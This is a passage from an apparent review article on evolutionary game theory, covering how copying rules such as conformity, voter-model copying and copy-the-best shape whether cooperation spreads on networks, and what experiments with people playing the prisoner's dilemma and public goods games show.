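When b/c is 2.8, three cooperators who start far apart have about a 30 percent chance of taking over the network, against about 10 percent for one cooperator. Compared with copying that ignores payoffs, copying that depends on payoffs lowers the chance for the three but raises it for the one. In large networks, the critical b/c ratio approaches k for every starting arrangement of cooperators.

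McAvoy and Allen (2019), in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection*, extended the method to populations with any fixed structure. A direct calculation generally needs one equation for every possible arrangement of strategies, and 100 players have about 10³⁰ arrangements. They used a system of equations whose size grows only as a power of the number of players. Payoffs again add a small correction to the result of random copying. Under death-birth updating on a network where players have different numbers of neighbours, the random-copying result is the degree-weighted initial share of cooperators.

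Some rules use payoffs but never help cooperation in the donation game. Chen and colleagues found this for birth-death updating, in which a player chosen according to its payoff passes its strategy to a random neighbour. Under weak selection, the chance of full cooperation is below the initial share of cooperators for every starting mix of cooperators and defectors.

*Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) varies how many neighbours a player compares and how much weight the player gives its own payoff. A player who ignores its own payoff and looks at only one neighbour has nothing to compare, so this rule reduces to the voter model however large the payoffs are. If players still ignore their own payoffs but compare two or more neighbours, the critical b/c on a regular graph is k(N − 2)/(N − 2k), the same as when they compare all their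 neighbours. If players instead compare their own payoff with one neighbour's and weight both equally, payoffs never favour cooperation.

### Copying the majority

Players can also ignore payoffs and follow the majority, which gives a very different curve from copying one neighbour at random. *Conformity Hinders the Evolution of Cooperation on Scale-Free Networks* (Peña, Volken and colleagues, 2009) studies a conformist rule in which a player picks a random neighbour and considers copying it only if most of the player's neighbours use that neighbour's strategy. The probability of copying is then the share of the player's neighbours who use that strategy.

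Suppose five of a player's eight neighbours cooperate. If the player defects, it picks a cooperator with probability 5/8 and then copies it with probability 2/8, so it switches about 16 percent of the time. If the player cooperates, it never switches. Under the voter model, a defector in this position would switch with probability 5/8 and a cooperator with probability 3/8.

When everyone followed the conformist rule on a scale-free network with a mean degree above 5, the initial majority took over unless the initial share was very close to 50 percent, so the curve was almost a single step at 50 percent. On rings, cooperators and defectors could coexist even with 12 neighbours per player, because each group can remain the local majority in its own stretch of the ring.

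#### Conformity in the prisoner's dilemma

In most simulations, Peña's group combined the two kinds of copying. At each update, a player used the conformist rule with probability α and proportional imitation otherwise. The game was the prisoner's dilemma with S = 0. In a fully mixed population, enough conformity creates a threshold at an initial share of

α / [2α − (1 − α)(T − 1)/T].

With T = 1.35, this requires α above about 0.21. At α = 0.3, the threshold is 72 percent. It is always above 50 percent in this game, because cooperators need a majority to make up for their lower payoffs.

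On rings of 10,000 players with eight neighbours each, conformity helped cooperation even when cooperators started in the minority. Conformity makes it easier for groups of cooperators to form and hold together. Only a narrow range of settings lay between those that produced full cooperation and those that produced full defection.

On scale-free networks with the same mean degree, initial shares of 45 and 55 percent cooperators could lead to very different outcomes. Conformity could help cooperators that started in the majority but clearly harmed those that started in the minority. Across a wide range of settings, some runs ended in full cooperation and others in full defection. That range of settings was widest when the initial share was close to 50 percent.

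The number of neighbours around a hub may explain much of this sensitivity. In a random start, the chance that most of a player's neighbours cooperate is:

| Initial share | Player with 8 neighbours | Hub with 200 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 26% | 7% |
| 55% | 48% | 91% |

A ten-point difference in the initial share thus changes the majority around most hubs, but around far fewer ordinary players. Under proportional imitation alone, the majority around a hub matters less, because hubs usually earn more than their neighbours and rarely copy them. Conformity ignores payoffs, so a hub can copy the majority even when it earns more than its neighbours.

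Peña and colleagues followed one such hub with T = 1.35 and α = 0.1. It started as a cooperator, but many of its neighbours defected in the first rounds. After about 100 rounds it copied a defector, and the remaining cooperators around it soon disappeared.

They also plotted 20 single runs at T = 1.35. Without conformity, the share of cooperators in each run rose gradually and settled around 90 percent. With conformity, each run moved quickly towards full cooperation or full defection. So on scale-free networks with conformity, an intermediate average reflects how many runs ended in full cooperation. Without conformity, it reflects the share of cooperators in populations where both strategies survive.

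### Mixing random copying with copy-the-best

Random copying can have a similar effect when players otherwise copy the best. In *Social imitation versus strategic choice, or consensus versus cooperation* (Vilone, Ramasco and colleagues, 2014), players copied a random neighbour (the voter model) with probability q and used the copy-the-best rule otherwise. The networks were Erdős–Rényi and scale-free graphs of 3,000 players. T was 1.4, a cooperator earned nothing from a defector, and two defectors each earned ε, which ranged from 0 to 0.5.

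For most values of q and ε, every run ended in full cooperation or full defection, so each average share that Vilone and colleagues plot for these settings is the fraction of their 1,000 runs that ended in full cooperation. Under copy-the-best alone, such networks generally end in full defection, and cooperation prevails only when ε is close to zero.

At ε = 0.05, a little random copying led to slightly more cooperation than copy-the-best alone. As q rose further, the average share of cooperators fell towards zero. But if q is exactly 1, payoffs play no part and the average stays at the initial share. In a network of this size, payoffs can determine the outcome even if agents consider them only occasionally, provided the simulation runs long enough.

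When Vilone and colleagues replaced copy-the-best with proportional imitation, all runs still ended in agreement, but at most 15 percent ended in full cooperation. When players chose whom to copy in proportion to their neighbours' payoffs, the outcome was close to random, with a slight bias towards defection.

With copy-the-best, low ε and high q, they also found a mixture that did not disappear. To check that the players weren't just slow to agree, they measured how the time to agreement grew with network size. At ε = 0.05, it grew exponentially on both types of network. On the Erdős–Rényi graphs with q = 0.5, their estimate implies that every additional 1,000 players multiplied the time by about 25. Under the voter model alone, going from 1,000 to 2,000 players on such a graph would only double the time.

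## What experiments with people show about imitation and starting levels

Every curve so far relating the final share of cooperators to the initial share depends on a copying rule that the researchers chose. Experiments can check whether people follow a similar rule. Participants play for real money at computers, each linked to a few anonymous neighbours, and decide for themselves how to play. After every round they see what their neighbours chose and usually what those neighbours earned, then make a single choice that applies to all their neighbours in the next round.

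### Cooperation falls with or without a fixed network

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) placed 400 students in groups of 16 on small lattices. In 15 groups the players kept the same neighbours, and in the other 10 they changed places after each round. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) put 169 students on a single larger lattice to give groups of cooperators more room to form.

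Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) recruited 1,229 people for *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*. About half played on a lattice and half on a network where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. For *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) returned to groups of 16 but hid the neighbours' earnings from some of them.

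All four experiments used the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs rescaled so that mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0, they compare as follows:

| Experiment | Neighbours | T and S | Rounds | Cooperating at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 4 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 25 | 70% | still falling |
| Grujić and colleagues, first run | 8 | 1.43 and 0 | 47 | over 50% | about 20% |
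| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 4, or 2 to 16 | 1.43 and 0 | 51 | about 60% | about 30% |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 4 | 1.25 and −0.25 | 50 | 50% | 30 to 40% |

In Traulsen's experiment, cooperation declined in the same way whether or not people kept the same neighbours. Cooperation also followed almost identical curves on Gracia-Lázaro's two networks, although models such as Poncela's suggest it should be higher where some players have many more neighbours than others. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), a reanalysis of the same data, gives a slightly higher final level of about 35 percent, again on both networks.

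Grujić's group also simulated the copy-the-best rule with their own lattice and payoffs. Depending on the initial arrangement, the simulated players ended with either no cooperation or nearly full cooperation. The simulations never produced the low, lasting level of cooperation seen among the students.

### Do people copy whoever earns most?

At first sight, most people copy the highest earner in their neighbourhood. Traulsen and colleagues found that, in groups with fixed neighbours, 62 percent of early choices matched what that player had just done, and the figure rose over time. In the experiment by Grujić and colleagues, it was above 70 percent.

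But with only two choices, many matches must occur by chance. To find out how many, Grujić's group moved the students to random places on the lattice a thousand times, keeping each student's sequence of choices. The shuffled data contained about as much apparent copying as the real data. In a questionnaire afterwards, no student claimed to have copied the best neighbour.

Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, applied the same test to Traulsen's data. In those data the highest earner was nearly always a defector, so anyone who defected for any reason appeared to be copying the highest earner. The researchers found slightly more matches than chance would produce, a statistically significant difference.

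In Traulsen's experiment, people sometimes switched to a strategy that none of their neighbours was using, which no copying rule allows. Cooperators whose four neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 28 percent of the time, and defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 25 percent of the time. The first figure rests on only 45 cases. If it is roughly right, a cooperator in the middle of a group would defect after three or four rounds on average, so the stars and blocks that survive for thousands of rounds under copy-the-best would soon break up.

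Röhl's group simulated copy-the-best with this much random switching and found no more cooperation on a lattice than in a mixed population, even on a much larger lattice. Without the random switching, groups of cooperators formed and grew when the lattice was large enough.

#### Responding to what neighbours do

Neighbours' choices predicted the students' behaviour better than neighbours' earnings did. Grujić and colleagues found that students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. In the second run of the experiment, their chance of cooperating again was above 50 percent when at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. Students who had just defected seldom switched to cooperating, and did so slightly less often when many neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues called this pattern moody conditional cooperation,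 because a player's response depends on their own last choice as well as their neighbours' choices.

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same pattern on both of their networks. Participants could see what each neighbour had earned per link, but the largest payoff gap in the neighbourhood did not predict whether a participant would cooperate next.

The best evidence that earnings do matter comes from Grujić and Lenaerts, because they varied what participants could see. Of their 144 participants, 80 saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, while 64 saw only the choices. Average cooperation was similar in both conditions, but participants who saw the earnings responded more strongly to the payoff gap. In the fitted model, someone 10 points behind switched about 44 percent of the time if they could see the gap and 35 percent if they couldn't. With no gap, both groups switched about 29 percent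 of the time.

The participants who saw no earnings also switched more often when they were further behind, although they could not have been comparing earnings. A cooperator surrounded by defectors earns little and has a good reason to stop cooperating, so low earnings and switching go together even without copying. Traulsen's group found that switching became more likely as the payoff gap grew, but that alone does not show that people copy higher earners. The difference between Grujić and Lenaerts's two conditions does suggest some copying, though they point out that seeing a neighbour earn more could simply provoke an emotional reaction.

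### Why the start would fade

Grujić and Lenaerts also fitted a simple equation to the choices of all their participants. For those who saw earnings, the chance of cooperating was about 0.18, plus 0.35 if the participant had cooperated in the last round, plus 0.027 for each neighbour who had. If a share x of the players cooperates and everyone has four neighbours, the average player has 4x cooperating neighbours. The expected share in the next round is therefore about

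0.18 + 0.46x.

The expected share of cooperators settles at 33 percent from any start, which is close to the observed share. From 90 percent, it falls to 59, 45 and 39 percent in the next three rounds. From 10 percent, it rises to 22, 28 and 31 percent. After five rounds, the two expected shares differ by less than 2 percentage points. Neither the arrangement of the cooperators nor the pattern of links affects the expected share, as long as everyone has four neighbours.

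The voter model also ignores payoffs, yet it preserved the average share of cooperators in Cimini and Sánchez's simulations. The difference is that its players switch only by copying a neighbour.

The equation leaves out the "moody" part, in which a player's response to neighbours depends on the player's own last choice. Including it adds a term in x², but in a fully mixed population the share of cooperators can still settle at only one level. Some defectors switch even when everyone defects, and some cooperators switch even when everyone cooperates, so the expected change in the share is positive at 0 and negative at 1. A quadratic curve with those signs at its ends crosses zero only once in between.

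The real decline took about ten rounds, longer than the equation implies. The equation also treats all participants as alike, but in the first run by Grujić's group, 41 of the 169 students always or nearly always defected, and 3 always or nearly always cooperated.

### Groups that start higher

These differences between people make it hard to learn anything from initial levels of cooperation that the researchers recorded but did not set. A group with many habitual cooperators will start with high cooperation and maintain it even if the first round has no influence on later ones.

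Grujić's group repeated their experiment with the same students in new positions. Cooperation started at 32 percent, compared with more than 50 percent the first time, and again settled near 20 percent. This is consistent with a final share that doesn't depend on the initial share, but the students' experience could also explain both the lower start and the later behaviour. They had by then played more than 100 rounds, and the number who defected always or nearly always had risen from 41 to 69.

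Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, saw the opposite pattern. They recruited people online for groups of 24, in which each person had five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, participants received 10 points and could contribute any number of them. Each point contributed returned 0.4 points to the contributor and gave 0.4 to each neighbour, so the contributor lost 0.6 points while the six people together received 2.4.

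Suri and Watts compared five networks, ranging from separate, fully linked groups of six to a small world and a random regular graph. In 23 sessions, contributions declined in much the same way on all five. Contributions tended to stay higher on networks where they were higher in the first round, and most of the small differences between networks disappeared once Suri and Watts adjusted for first-round contributions.

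Suri and Watts used this to reinterpret a 2007 experiment by Cassar, who had found less cooperation on small-world networks than on rings or random networks. Her groups of 18 people played for 80 rounds. The gap in cooperation between the networks was about the same at the end as in the first 20 rounds, so they attribute it to the groups' initial levels of cooperation and not to the network. With only three groups per network, a few more cooperative people in some of them could easily produce such a gap.

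The sessions also lasted only ten rounds. If contributions approach a common level slowly, sessions that start at different levels will still differ at the end. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, cooperation took between 10 and 25 rounds to settle.

### Planting cooperators and defectors

Only Suri and Watts's experiments, among those described here, deliberately changed how many people cooperated from the first round. In 30 further sessions, a computer secretly played 4 of the 24 positions. In some sessions it contributed all 10 points every round, and in others it contributed nothing in any round. Suri and Watts placed these positions so that nearly every participant had exactly one as a neighbour.

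Planted cooperators raised the contributions of the other 20 players, and planted defectors lowered them. The effect was about as large on the random regular graph as in the separate groups of six. For each extra point the planted cooperators contributed, the other 20 players together contributed from 0.8 more points on the small-world network to 1.4 more on a ring of loosely linked groups.

In 20 more sessions, Suri and Watts placed the four planted cooperators in two adjacent pairs, which left some participants two steps away from them. Those participants contributed no more than people in the same positions had in sessions without planted players. People next to two planted cooperators contributed less than people next to one, perhaps because their neighbours' generosity tempted them to keep their own points. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and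 Fluid Social Networks*, describe earlier experiments as clear evidence that cooperation spreads from person to person, but on fixed networks Suri and Watts found this only between direct neighbours.

These sessions come closest to testing the effect of the initial share, but the planted players kept contributing for all ten rounds, so their neighbours had a reason to respond in every round. In the models, initial cooperators can defect after the first round.

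Planting people with a known disposition has also worked in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* reports an experiment that first identified participants with a strong preference for fair offers. When these people occupied the positions with the most neighbours, offers became fairer across the network. This intervention too changes who holds the important positions throughout the game, and it concerns fairness rather than cooperation.

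### When cooperation lasts

Cooperation does not always decline. In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had used the wrong payoffs. They had people play the donation game on ring networks. In this game, weak selection favours cooperation on a large network if the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, exceeds the number of neighbours, k.

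In the first experiment, 109 students played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and b/c = 6. Cooperation stayed high when people kept the same neighbours and declined when they changed places every round. In the second, 1,163 people played 15 rounds online, with 2, 4 or 6 neighbours and b/c of 2, 4 or 6. In the second half of the game, cooperation levelled off where b/c exceeded the number of neighbours and kept falling otherwise. Where it levelled off, cooperators had more cooperating neighbours than defectors did, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

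The condition also applies to other prisoner's dilemmas if one replaces b/c with

(1 + T − S) / (T − S − 1).

This gives a ratio of 3 for Traulsen's game, where players had four neighbours, and 5.67 for the game run by Grujić's group, where they had eight. Rand and colleagues point out that both ratios are too low to meet the condition. In Grujić and Lenaerts's experiment the ratio was 5 with four neighbours, and cooperation still fell, which they took as evidence against the condition. But their groups had only 16 players. For a population that small, the formula of Chen and colleagues from the last section requires a ratio above 7, so theory would not have predicted that cooperation would succeed at a ratio of 5.

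Gracia-Lázaro's lattice is a more serious exception. Cooperation fell to about 30 percent even though the ratio was 5.67, above the threshold of about 4.04 for 625 players with four neighbours each. Rand and colleagues object that the experiment was run only once on each network.

Even where the condition holds, lasting cooperation may not come from copying. With only two neighbours and a large benefit, people can easily reward a neighbour who cooperates and punish one who stops. Rand's group argue that repeated contact is not enough to sustain cooperation, because cooperation declined among fixed neighbours when b/c was too low. But a low benefit and many neighbours would also make reciprocity harder.

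Rand and colleagues recorded initial cooperation without varying it. People might reach the same steady level from any start, or that level might persist only because so many cooperated at first. An experiment could test this by having a computer make everyone's first choice, with 20 percent cooperating in some groups and 80 percent in others, and then letting the participants decide for themselves.
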